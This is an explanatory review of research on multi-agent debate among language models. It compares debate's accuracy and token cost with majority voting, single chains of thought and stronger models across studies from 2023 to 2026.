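# Does multi-agent debate make language models more accurate than a single stronger evaluator?

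## What exactly is being compared?

Multi-agent debate is a method for getting better answers from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several instances of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. A vote or a judge then decides the final answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) described one of the first versions in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. For their survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to July 2025 and counted 14 qualifying studies from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025.

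The survey found no widely accepted definition of debate. Its criteria require at least two AI agents that discuss the same task and can make opposing arguments over several rounds. They exclude a single model reviewing its own draft and teams of agents that split a job into parts and pass the results along.

Whether debate improves accuracy depends heavily on the rival method a researcher picks, and on how the researcher counts the cost of each.

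### Sampling, voting and judging

A language model writes in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software running it picks one according to a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs give much the same text. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks less probable tokens, and one different token early in a calculation can lead to a different answer. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) uses a temperature of 0.7 to balance determinism and variety.

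Varying a model's answers can make it less accurate. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, gave 150 grade-school arithmetic problems to Ministral 3 8B, a small open model. The model got 90.7% right when it answered once at temperature 0, but 74.7% when the result was a vote over three answers sampled at temperature 0.7. Some sampled answers contained faulty arithmetic or no result the scoring program could read. Hu and colleagues suspect the temperature was badly tuned, though each sampled answer also had a third of the single answer's token limit.

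In this literature, an agent is one instance of a model with its own prompt and conversation history. A homogeneous team consists of copies of one model, whose answers may differ only because of random sampling. A heterogeneous team uses different models. Of the 151 debate designs in the survey, 81.5% used homogeneous teams and 27.8% used heterogeneous ones, with some designs trying both.

Chain of thought means prompting or training a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In self-consistency, the researcher samples several independent chains from one model and takes the most common final answer. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) explains why this works by treating each answer as a biased coin toss. If the model has a better than even chance of answering a question correctly, adding samples moves the majority vote's chance of being right towards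 100%, and if the chance is below even, towards 0%. With nine votes, the majority is right about 73% of the time when each answer has a 60% chance of being correct, and about 27% of the time when each has a 40% chance. Voting does somewhat better than this on real questions, because the wrong answers often differ from one another and the right one can then win with less than half the votes.

An evaluator, also called a judge or verifier, is a model or program that decides whether an answer is right or which of several answers is best. Voting doesn't require an evaluator because it only involves counting answers.

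### The debate procedure

In one transcript that Du and colleagues published, two copies of the same ChatGPT model work out how many people a man lost to if he arm-wrestled 20 and beat 80% of them. They first solve the problem separately. One sets up an unnecessary equation and gets 25, which is more people than the man wrestled. The other takes 20% of 20 and gets 4.

Each agent then receives the other's full solution, with an instruction to answer again "using the solutions from other agents as additional information". The agent that had answered 25 now answers 4, and its partner stays at 4. The revised solution includes a claim that the other solution has a calculation error, yet it reaches the same result. Another round changes neither answer, so the final answer is 4. A change from a wrong answer to a right one is called a corrective flip.

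The same steps can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In another of their transcripts, a concert-goer reports an audience of 48, which overstates the true figure by 20%. One agent correctly divides 48 by 1.2 and gets 40. The other subtracts 20% from 48 and gets 38.4. After reading that solution, the first agent changes its answer from 40 to 38.4, a harmful flip, and the other agent rounds 38.4 to 38.

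*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) finds that when agents still disagree at the end, most systems use a majority vote, a judge, or a rule that the agents continue until nobody objects. Experimenters often prefer odd-sized teams so that votes do not tie. The agents write simultaneously in 47.0% of the surveyed designs, as in the examples above, and take turns in 42.4%, so that later speakers see what earlier ones have just written.

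Papers count rounds differently, so the number of answers is the safer figure to compare. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, call the independent answers round one, so three agents over three rounds write nine answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, also ran debates of nine answers, but describe them as three agents and two rounds. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) labels the independent stage "Round 0".

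"Debate" can also mean an arrangement in which agents argue before a judge. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) gives debate two purposes, only one of which is producing answers, and Du and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier proposal in which AI agents argue before a human, who decides. When solvers debate, they pool their work, any of them may change its answer, and the experimenter scores the team's final answer. In a debate before a judge, the agents may have to defend fixed positions, so that one argues for a wrong answer throughout, and the experimenter scores the judge's decision. This design is mainly of interest when the judge knows less than the debaters. Solvers who hand their transcript to a judge model at the end are still pooling their work, provided they were free to revise their answers.

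### Four rivals

The easiest baseline to beat is a single answer from the same model. A debate that generates nine answers has eight more chances to produce the right one, so higher accuracy than a single answer cannot show that the discussion helped.

Comparing a debate with a vote over equally many independent answers removes the debate's advantage of generating more answers. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math questions. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, and a nine-answer debate 83.0%. A vote over three independent answers reached 82.5%, and a vote over nine reached 88.2%. The debate was therefore 6.3 points more accurate than a single answer but 5.2 points less accurate than a vote over the same number of answers. When a debate combines different models, a fair vote uses the same models in the same proportions,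 as Ferreira and colleagues' controls did. Otherwise, a gain from including a stronger model could be mistaken for a benefit of discussion.

A debate that beat the matched vote might still be a poor use of compute, because the compute for nine short answers could instead go to one long chain of thought or a call to a stronger model. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), by Tran and Kiela, makes this kind of comparison on questions that require several linked facts.

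The remaining alternative to debate is a better evaluator, which chooses more accurately among the same answers. *Minority Sentinel* reports 1,754 debates among agents built on models from different companies. The majority answer was right in 74.3% of them. An oracle, a hypothetical selector that always picks a correct answer when one is present, would have scored 84.3%. The ten-point gap is the most an evaluator could gain over the majority vote by choosing better among the agents' existing answers, and a real evaluator would gain less.

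Models can also debate as judges, and the natural comparison is then with the best single judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested seven debate set-ups among small models acting as judges. The best set-up reached 87.04% accuracy, against 89.55% for the best individual judge. Every debater in that set-up was the same model, which scored 87.81% on its own.

These comparisons are not interchangeable. Debate can be more accurate than a single answer but less accurate than a vote. Even if debate beats a vote, changing the model or the evaluator might have been a better choice.

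### Counting the cost

A matched budget gives both methods the same limit, which Wang and colleagues measure in three ways: the number of times the model runs, the total tokens, and the monetary cost. Total tokens are those the model reads, *n_I*, plus those it generates, *n_O*. The cost is *c* = *α₁n_I* + *α₂n_O*, where *α₁* and *α₂* are the prices per token read and generated. When a provider draws several samples in parallel from one prompt, Wang and colleagues count that prompt once.

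If three agents debate for three rounds, they generate nine answers, so the fair vote has nine samples. In this example, the question takes 100 tokens and each answer takes 300. In the second and third rounds, each agent also reads at least the question and the other two agents' latest answers, and at most its whole conversation so far, including its own answers.

| Method | Calls | Tokens generated | Tokens read | Total tokens |
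|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over nine answers | 9 | 2,700 | 100 | 2,800 |
| Debate, latest peer answers only | 9 | 2,700 | 4,300 | 7,000 |
| Debate, whole conversation | 9 | 2,700 | 8,800 | 11,500 |

Debate and voting make the same number of calls and generate the same number of tokens, but debate uses 2.5 to 4.1 times as many tokens in total. Ferreira and colleagues measured similar ratios across 23 small open models and five tasks. A nine-answer debate generated 1.06 times as many tokens as the nine-sample vote but used 3.42 times as many in total.

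It also took 1.61 times as long. Elapsed time is a separate measure because, as *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) points out, repeated samples from one model can run in parallel, while each round of a debate has to wait for the one before.

Matching on calls or generated tokens therefore favors debate. If debate only ties the single evaluator on accuracy under such a match, it has used more total tokens for the same result. The extra cost depends on prices, and providers' discounts for text that a model has already processed can reduce the cost of re-reading.

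Methods held to the same limit can still use very different amounts of computation. Hu and colleagues allowed every method up to 960 generated tokens per question on MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. With Llama 3.1 8B, a three-call vote typically generated 26 tokens and a seven-call debate 518. Debate generated about 20 times as much text but cost only 2.4 times as much ($0.00319 a question against $0.00133), because both methods re-sent about 2,000 tokens of passages with every call, and those input tokens made up most of the cost. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) objects on similar grounds to the shared limit in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which was 20 calls or 10,000 tokens. It instead measures the resources each method actually used and compares the method with a vote that used the same amount.

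Thinking tokens are the working that a reasoning model generates before the answer it presents. Tran and Kiela hold these equal, which tests how well each method uses a given amount of reasoning and leaves the re-reading out. The two are not always separable, however. A model can handle only so many tokens at once, a limit known as its context window, and Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, study the case in which reading and thinking share a fixed window. The room left for reasoning is

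*g* = *W* − *q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*,

where *W* is the window, *q* the question, *n* the number of agents, *m* the length of one peer's message and *c* a small fixed overhead (not the money cost above). With a window of 2,000 tokens, the same 100-token question and 300-token messages, and setting the overhead aside, an independent sampler has 1,900 tokens to reason in. A member of a three-agent debate has 1,300, and a member of a six-agent debate 400.

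Such limits can distort an experiment without anyone noticing. Ferreira and colleagues found that long debates among five of their models had overflowed the context window, so agents returned empty final answers, which the scoring program marked wrong. Debate trailed the vote by an average of 1.84 points before the window was enlarged and by 0.06 points afterward. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, a different limit put the vote at a disadvantage. The software had mistakenly capped eight reasoning models at 4,096 thinking tokens. This cut off many independent answers mid-derivation, while debaters in later rounds could finish early by building on their peers' answers. Debate appeared to lead by 3.2 points under this cap, but with the intended 40,960 tokens it trailed by 0.6, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

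## What did the first debate experiments show?

The first debate experiments, run in 2023 and 2024, are now dated because almost all of them used GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. By August 2023, its successor GPT-4 could already solve 95.5% of a sample of GSM8K problems in a single attempt, in tests by Huang and colleagues. The early designs still matter because many later papers copied them. Motger and colleagues conclude that the field settled on a narrow pattern by convention, without systematically comparing the alternatives.

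### The original gains

Du and colleagues tested debate on six tasks, mostly with three agents and two rounds. For the three reasoning tasks, the agents evaluated arithmetic expressions such as 12+15×21+0−3×27, solved GSM8K math problems, and recommended the next move in chess games between grandmasters. The chess program Stockfish scored the recommended moves. For the other three tasks, which tested factual accuracy, the agents wrote short biographies of computer scientists, answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection, and named legal chess moves. Another language model graded the biographies.

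| Task | One answer | One agent reviewing its own answer | Vote over three answers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K (%) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Chess move quality (score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 105.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies (%) | 66.0 | 68.3 | not tested | 73.8 |
| MMLU (%) | 63.9 | 57.7 | not tested | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves (%) | 29.3 | 38.8 | not tested | 45.2 |

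Debate came first on every task. On the five tasks scored in percentages, it beat a single answer by between 7 and 16 points.

None of the methods compared with debate in the table generated as many answers as debate did. In Du and colleagues' illustrations, the independent answers count as round one, so three agents over two rounds write six answers, twice as many as the vote had. The factual tasks had no voting baseline. Voting on free-form biographies is hard, but it would have been easy on MMLU, whose questions are multiple choice.

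The samples were also small, at about 100 questions for most tasks. On GSM8K the margins of error were ±3.5 points for debate and ±3.9 for the vote, so debate's four-point lead could easily be chance. Its lead on arithmetic looks firmer, but it shrank from 12.8 points in the 2023 preprint to 6.8 in the version that Du and colleagues published in 2024. Debate scored 81.8% in both versions, while the vote's score rose from 69.0% to 75.0%.

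Du and colleagues also argue that debate does more than amplify a correct answer that one agent already had, because sometimes all the agents start out wrong and still end up right. Two agents working out 10+20×23+3−11×18 first answered 269 and 369. After reading each other's work, both gave the correct answer, 275, which a vote over their first answers could not have produced. But the example doesn't show that reading the other solution helped. The model got 67% of such expressions right in one attempt, so two fresh attempts would probably have produced 275 at least once.

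### Opposing roles

Du and colleagues noticed that their agents were "agreeable", and suspected that training on human feedback had made them so. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, described a related weakness they called "degeneration of thought". Once a model has settled on an answer, asking it to reflect rarely produces a new idea, even when the answer is wrong.

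In one of their examples, the task is to find how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. GPT-3.5 divided the large circumference by the small one and got 3. When told to check its work, it wrongly confirmed that it had used the right formula. The correct answer is 4, because traveling around the large circle adds one turn.

To fix this, they assigned the agents opposing roles. An affirmative debater answers, then a negative debater, prompted to disagree, gives its own answer and reasons. After each round, a judge model either picks a solution or lets the debate continue, up to three rounds in total. On the circle problem, the negative debater pointed out the missing turn, and the judge accepted 4.

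On 200 arithmetic questions with similar traps, GPT-3.5 got 26.0% right in a single answer, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 on its own got 51.0%, so using the stronger model improved accuracy much more than debate did. Debate did better against GPT-4 on the other task, translating ambiguous Chinese sentences into English. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both translated one sentence literally, as "eat up an enemy division", while the debate arrived at "eliminate". For sentences with ambiguous words like this one, professional translators rated GPT-3.5 at 3.14 out of 5, GPT-4 at 3.41 and the GPT-3.5 debate at 3.78. Where the ambiguity depended on context, debate and GPT-4 were nearly equal, at 3.67 and 3.65.

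Liang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which the obvious answer is usually wrong. If the first answer is wrong about three times in four, an agent told to contradict it will usually be attacking a mistake. On a task the model mostly gets right, the same agent would mostly be attacking correct answers. The results therefore can't show that opposing roles help in general, and later work suggests they don't. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a broader comparison, Du and colleagues' cooperative format beat single-agent methods on most datasets, while the adversarial format did worse than the cooperative one and sometimes worse than the single-agent methods.

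The self-consistency vote may also have been a weak baseline. Liang and colleagues generally set the temperature to 0, so the sampled answers would have varied little unless they raised it for this method.

In their follow-up tests, adding a third and a fourth debater lowered the average translation rating from 3.69 to 3.58 and then 3.49, which they put down to models losing track of long transcripts. Telling debaters to disagree on every point worked less well than asking for moderate disagreement. They also found that a GPT-4 judge preferred a GPT-4 debater to a GPT-3.5 one, by 136 decisions to 52 when GPT-4 argued the negative side and 120 to 77 when it argued the affirmative. They interpret this as favoritism towards the judge's own model, but GPT-4 was also the better translator in their results, so the judge may partly have been choosing better translations.

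### The same number of answers

Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first direct check in October 2023. They reran Du and colleagues' GSM8K experiment with the same prompts on a version of GPT-3.5, but used the full test set instead of 100 problems. Debate had beaten a vote among three answers by four points in the original experiment. In the rerun, it led by 0.7 points after one round of discussion and 0.5 after two.

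Debate was less accurate than a vote over the same number of answers. With six answers each, debate scored 83.2% and the vote 85.3%. With nine, the vote led by the 5.2 points reported earlier. The vote therefore wins whether Du and colleagues' two rounds count as six answers or nine. Three more independent samples raised the vote's accuracy by 2.9 points, while the extra round of discussion did not improve debate's.

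Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is better understood as a form of voting, in which the models reach agreement by reading each other's answers instead of having a program count them. Their experiments on self-review help explain why the reading might add so little. When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers twice, its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. When the experimenters used the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose to 84.3% and 89.7%. The model could often produce a right answer on a later attempt, but it could not reliably tell which of its answers to keep.

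This experiment tested one debate format on one dataset. In 2024, Wang, Jain and colleagues extended it to five datasets covering mathematics, common sense and questions that combine several facts. They compared debates with six agents and three rounds, which produced 18 answers, with a vote over up to 20 answers. Voting was more accurate on four datasets and about as accurate as debate on the fifth, HotpotQA. The two methods are identical for the first six answers, which the agents give independently. After that, accuracy rose more slowly with debate than with voting.

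### Settings and prompts

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) examined whether debate was losing because researchers had configured it badly. They used GPT-3.5 on seven datasets. Three were medical, including 1,273 questions from MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam. The others covered reading comprehension, hard science, chess and 50 of Liang and colleagues' trick questions. They tried many configurations of three debate systems, including Du and colleagues' and Liang and colleagues', and of several rival methods, such as Medprompt, which combines worked examples, shuffled answer options and a vote.

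No method was the most accurate on every dataset. With each system at its best settings, Medprompt scored 65% on the medical dataset MedQA, Du and colleagues' debate method 64%, self-consistency and a single agent 60% each, and Liang and colleagues' debate method 58%. Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy. On the 500 questions of PubMedQA, another medical dataset, a debate with four agents and three rounds cost $18.22 and scored 71%, while Medprompt cost $7.50 and scored 77%.

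Choosing the best configuration after seeing the scores inflates the results of any method with many settings to adjust. Smit and colleagues therefore also held out one dataset at a time, chose each system's settings on the others of the same kind, and tested them on the held-out one. On medical questions, every system except Liang and colleagues' debate beat a single agent, and self-consistency and Medprompt scored highest. On non-medical questions, a single agent beat every system except self-consistency and Liang and colleagues' debate.

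How readily the agents agreed mattered more than any other setting. Smit and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling an agent to agree with the others a given percentage of the time. On 376 medical licensing questions, tuning this percentage improved Liang and colleagues' system by about 15% and Du and colleagues' by about 5%. At 90% agreement, Liang and colleagues' system went from worst to best on the full MedQA set, ahead of Medprompt. On the trick questions, disagreement helped instead, as one would expect if opposing roles help mainly when the first answer is usually wrong.

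That is fair evidence that the early comparisons undersold debate, but the MedQA record is weaker evidence than it looks. Smit and colleagues chose the setting using 376 MedQA questions, and the results they reported included those questions. The setting also worked well with GPT-4, but not with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. Some of the improvement may have come from reversing a loss of accuracy that debate itself had caused. Before tuning, the second agent in Liang and colleagues' debates contradicted the first even when the first was right, so the final answers were less accurate than those the first agent had initially given.

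Single agents also have settings that can be changed, such as whether the prompt includes a worked example. In *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 with and without a worked example on 460 logic problems, 100 GSM8K problems and 100 commonsense questions. They compared a single agent with the two original debate formats and their own format, in which six agents talk in two groups and then vote. The scores below are averages over the three tasks.

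| Method | No worked example (%) | Worked example (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Du and colleagues' debate, three agents | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| Du and colleagues' debate, six agents | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| Liang and colleagues' debate | 63.4 | 70.0 |
| Group discussion, six agents | 70.8 | 74.5 |

Without the example, most of the discussions beat the single agent. When all of them received it, the single agent gained 8.2 points, more than the discussions did, and had the highest average. Here the difference in computation favored debate, since the single agent answered once while the teams could discuss for up to three rounds. The remaining differences of a point or two are weak evidence with samples this small. Even with the example, the group discussion scored slightly higher than the single agent on the logic problems alone, 77.4% to 76.1%.

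Teams that mixed GPT-3.5 with two Google models, Bard and Gemini Pro, followed a similar pattern. Without a worked example, the group discussion averaged 76.9%, against 74.4% for Gemini Pro, the strongest member, working alone. With a worked example, the group averaged 78.7% and Gemini Pro 78.6%, so the team had almost no advantage over its best member. The weaker models improved over the rounds as they read Gemini Pro's answers.

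Huang and colleagues had seen the same thing with self-review. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and reviewing its drafts raised the share it included from 44% to 67%. But the original prompt lacked a clear instruction to include all of them. When Huang and colleagues added one, the first draft included 81.8% of the concepts, and reviewing it lowered the share to 75.1%.

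### The position at the end of 2024

By then, there was good evidence that debate could beat a single plainly prompted answer from GPT-3.5, at least in mathematics. There was also fairly good evidence that most of that gain came from generating more answers, since voting did as well as debate or better in both studies that compared them using similar numbers of answers.

The results on factual tasks were less settled. Nobody had compared Du and colleagues' gains on biographies and MMLU with a vote among the same number of answers, and Huang and colleagues repeated only the mathematics experiments. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared mixed teams with single models but not with a vote among the same three models, so nobody could tell whether the teams' advantage without a worked example came from the discussion or from having three different models. Although some experiments included GPT-4,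 most of the evidence came from GPT-3.5, which often failed on problems that newer models solved easily.

Researchers have since run much larger comparisons at matched budgets, and the results have mostly been unfavorable to debate. In Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings.

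## Does debate beat a vote that costs the same?

In the largest matched comparisons, debate and voting are about equally accurate. Debate was clearly ahead on a paired statistical test in only 0.5% of Nguyen and colleagues' 980 settings. Some other studies report that debate or a related method leads by one to three points, and others report that it trails by the same margin. Differences that small are hard to trust, because changing the prompt or the way a program extracts the answers can move a score by ten points.

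### Against a single chain of thought

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five published debate methods on nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Two of the methods were Du and colleagues' cooperative format and Liang and colleagues' opposing roles. In the third, Exchange-of-Thought, agents with different personas also see how consistent each peer's answers have been. In the fourth, ChatEval, agents play a member of the public, a critic and a scientist, and speak in turn. The fifth, AgentVerse, assigns expert roles to suit the question and adds an evaluator that can call for another round. Zhang and colleagues ran each method's published code and adjusted the number of rounds so that each made about six calls per question.

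No debate method beat a single chain of thought in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Four methods won about 15% of the time, and Liang and colleagues' method never won. By Zhang and colleagues' count, debate did beat a bare prompt in 34 of 45 comparisons on GPT-4o-mini, so the results are compatible with early papers that used a bare prompt as their baseline.

The scores below are averages for GPT-4o-mini over the seven benchmarks that do not involve programming, where a vote is possible.

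| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 74.0 |
| Single chain of thought | 79.0 |
| Self-consistency | 80.4 |
| Liang and colleagues' debate | 71.3 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 75.4 |
| AgentVerse | 76.7 |
| Du and colleagues' debate | 77.7 |
| ChatEval | 78.2 |
| Du and colleagues' debate, told to reason step by step | 80.5 |
| ChatEval, told to reason step by step | 79.5 |

The last two rows show that most of the deficit in Du and colleagues' format came from a missing instruction. The standard multiple-choice prompt ended with "The answer is", which invites a model to answer at once. The prompts for the single chain of thought and the vote included an instruction to reason first, but those for Du and colleagues' format and ChatEval did not. When Zhang and colleagues gave the debaters the same instruction, Du and colleagues' format gained 2.8 points and drew level with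 self-consistency.

Even without the instruction, the format did better in mathematics than the paper's text suggests. According to the text, it trailed chain of thought on all nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, but the results table shows it ahead on GSM8K (94.9% to 93.6%) and the harder MATH benchmark (75.4% to 72.9%).

AgentVerse scored 86% on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, against 78% for chain of thought. Unlike the other methods, AgentVerse had the advantage of running the program and showing the agents the result.

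Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the debates were too small. On three benchmarks, they raised the number of agents from three to nine and the number of rounds from two to four, for the methods that allowed it. This rarely changed which approach was more accurate. The exception was Exchange-of-Thought on GSM8K, which kept improving as agents were added and eventually passed chain of thought. Self-consistency improved more steadily with extra samples and was usually more accurate than debate at similar token counts.

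### Against the same number of answers

Ferreira and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison in which debate and voting used the same number of answers. They tested 23 open models from eleven developers, most of them small enough to run on one or two graphics cards. They chose small models because a model that already answers nearly everything correctly leaves debate little to improve. Three agents debated for three rounds under Du and colleagues' protocol, and the researchers compared this with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Each task had 100 questions, identical for every method, apart from the GPQA Diamond science set.

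| Task | One answer (%) | Debate (%) | Vote over nine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| GSM-Symbolic (altered GSM8K problems) | 88.8 | 91.5 | 91.1 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 55.5 | 60.8 | 62.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.1 | 54.3 | 54.9 |

Debate beat a single answer by three to seven points on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, much as Du and colleagues had reported. The vote beat it by about as much. On the four main tasks, the only statistically significant difference between debate and the vote was the vote's 2.3-point lead on CommonsenseQA. The result was the same on GSM-Symbolic, which tests whether models had memorized the original problems.

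The experiment also supplies the voting baseline that Du and colleagues' tests on MMLU and biographies lacked. With that baseline, debate and voting tie on MMLU. On biographies, 55.6% of the debaters' checkable claims were correct, compared with 64.6% of those in nine independently written drafts. Ferreira and colleagues pooled the claims from all nine drafts before scoring them, so the second figure does not describe a finished biography that a reader could use.

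Mixed-model teams did no better, scoring about one point below a vote over the same models. In a separate test of ten such teams, almost all of the gain from debate came from the first exchange of answers. A vote over the teams' first answers averaged 84.6% across four tasks. Accuracy rose to 87.2% after the agents read one another's answers once, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% through the fifth round. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy peaked at 81.0% after the first exchange and fell to 78.6% by the fifth round.

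Some of the first exchange's benefit may come from answering a second time rather than from reading other agents' answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents that revised their own answers in isolation generally scored higher than debaters and used less than half as many tokens.

Overflowing transcripts distorted Ferreira and colleagues' first results. With seven agents, one 27-billion-parameter model left 93% to 100% of its final-round answers empty on several tasks. Its debate accuracy on GPQA rose from 24% to 82% when the context window grew from about 16,000 tokens to 131,000. The window must hold the number of agents times the number of rounds times the tokens each agent may write in a turn. Three agents with 40,000 thinking tokens each nearly fill the larger window by round three.

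The corrected tables still contain some odd results. Phi-4-mini scored 96% on arithmetic with a single answer but only 67% with a majority vote over nine answers. A vote should almost never do that much worse than a single answer, so the scoring program probably misread or lost some of the answers. Without this model, the vote would lead debate on arithmetic, 91.7% to 91.3%, instead of trailing it. On MMLU-Pro, three Qwen3.5 models also scored 8 to 11 points lower with the vote than with a single answer. Gaps of less than a point between these averages therefore mean very little.

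### Results in debate's favor

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found the opposite ranking. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and compared methods by estimated computing time, allowing each method up to about 20 times what a single chain of thought takes. A single chain was right 64.3% of the time. The best vote, over ten answers, reached 68.7%, and the best debate, with four agents and two rounds, reached 70.0%.

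Mixture-of-agents did best, at 71.4%. Several instances of a model each write an answer, then a second layer of instances reads all the answers and each writes an improved version. Further layers do the same, and a single instance writes the final answer from the previous layer's answers. The best configuration had five models and four layers, for a total of 16 calls. Each layer receives answers only from the layer before it, so the prompts don't grow the way a debate transcript does.

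The cost model deserves a closer look, since it is kinder to debate than a count of tokens. A model processes its whole prompt at once, and the speed of the processor's arithmetic usually limits this step. It then writes one token at a time, and for each one the hardware has to fetch all the model's weights from memory, which is slower. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate the two times as

time per token read = 2*P* / (*N* × *F*)

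time per token written = *P* × *b* / (*B* × *N* × *M*)

where *P* is the number of parameters, *b* the bytes that store each one, *B* the number of requests processed together, *N* the number of graphics processors, *F* the operations each performs per second and *M* the bytes each can fetch per second. With their values (70 billion parameters at half a byte each, 16 requests and eight A100 processors), reading a token takes about 14 microseconds and writing one about 176. A token read therefore costs about a twelfth as much as a token written.

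The three-agent debate in the earlier example used 2.5 to 4.1 times as many total tokens as a nine-answer vote, but under this cost model it costs only 1.12 to 1.26 times as much. Which ratio applies to a customer depends on how the provider prices tokens read and tokens written. Amazon's prices for Llama 3.1 8B, which Hu and colleagues paid, are the same for both, so a customer there would pay 2.5 to 4.1 times as much for the debate.

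The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 70% accuracy on 1,000 questions, it is 1.45 points, which gives a 95% margin of ±2.8 points. If two methods were tested on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the margin for the difference between them would be ±4.0 points, which is larger than either lead.

That is too strict here, because all the methods answered the same questions, so only the questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If these make up a share *D* of the total, the margin of error is roughly 1.96√(*D*/*n*). Debate's 1.3-point lead over the vote would exceed this margin only if *D* were below about 4%, and mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead only if *D* were below about 19%. Wunderlich and colleagues do not report *D*. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with smaller models, exactly one of debate and a three-answer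 vote was right on 20% of MuSiQue questions for one model and 28% for the other. Debate's lead is therefore probably within the margin of error, and mixture-of-agents' lead is borderline.

The comparison also has a selection effect, because the scores above are each method's best, from 34 configurations in all. Debate and mixture-of-agents each have two settings to vary while the vote has one, so they had more chances of a lucky high score. Wunderlich and colleagues reply that neighboring configurations show the same pattern. This is somewhat reassuring, but those configurations answered the same 1,000 questions, so they would share any luck in which questions were drawn. Mixture-of-agents also did well when they repeated the runs on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and with Llama 3.1 8B, which is better evidence.

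Their practical advice is better supported because it agrees with other work. Debate improved with up to four agents and got worse with more. Extra rounds lowered accuracy with two agents and made no visible difference with more agents, and the best debate always had two rounds, so they recommend adding agents before rounds. The most efficient mixture-of-agents set-ups had one more model than layers, and most of the gain was reached at about five times the cost of a single chain. Below about three times the cost of a single chain, they recommend a simple vote.

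*M3MAD-Bench* also reports a slight advantage for debate. It uses up to 500 questions from each of 13 datasets, seven of text and six with images. On text, Du and colleagues' debate format averaged 62.2% across five models, and self-consistency averaged 61.6%. Debate used six answers and self-consistency used five, so the comparison was not quite equal. The debate format with opposing roles did worst on Llama 3.1 8B, averaging 38.2% compared with 51.0% for a single answer.

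Debate's lead over the vote was larger on images, 43.4% to 39.6%. But the vote counted step-by-step answers, and telling these models to reason step by step often made them worse at questions about images. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 45.4% right when it answered directly and 26.0% when it reasoned step by step. The vote scored 27.0% and debate 42.6%. Without PathVQA, debate's average lead on images falls from 3.8 points to 2.1. A vote over direct answers would have been a fairer comparison, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

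Another format, which gives each agent a different reasoning strategy, did even better on images, averaging 44.7%, but averaged only 57.5% on text. One of its agents answered image questions directly, which may explain part of the difference.

In *M3MAD-Bench*, adding agents appeared to help and adding rounds did not, in line with Wunderlich and colleagues, but the evidence on agents is thin. Llama's score on MATH rose from 53.4% with two agents to 56.6% with six, with a dip back to 53.4% at four, and each figure has a margin of about ±4.4 points. *M3MAD-Bench* also reports a manual review of 100 failed debates. In 65 of them the agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions, and in 17 a correct answer came up but was not chosen as the final answer.

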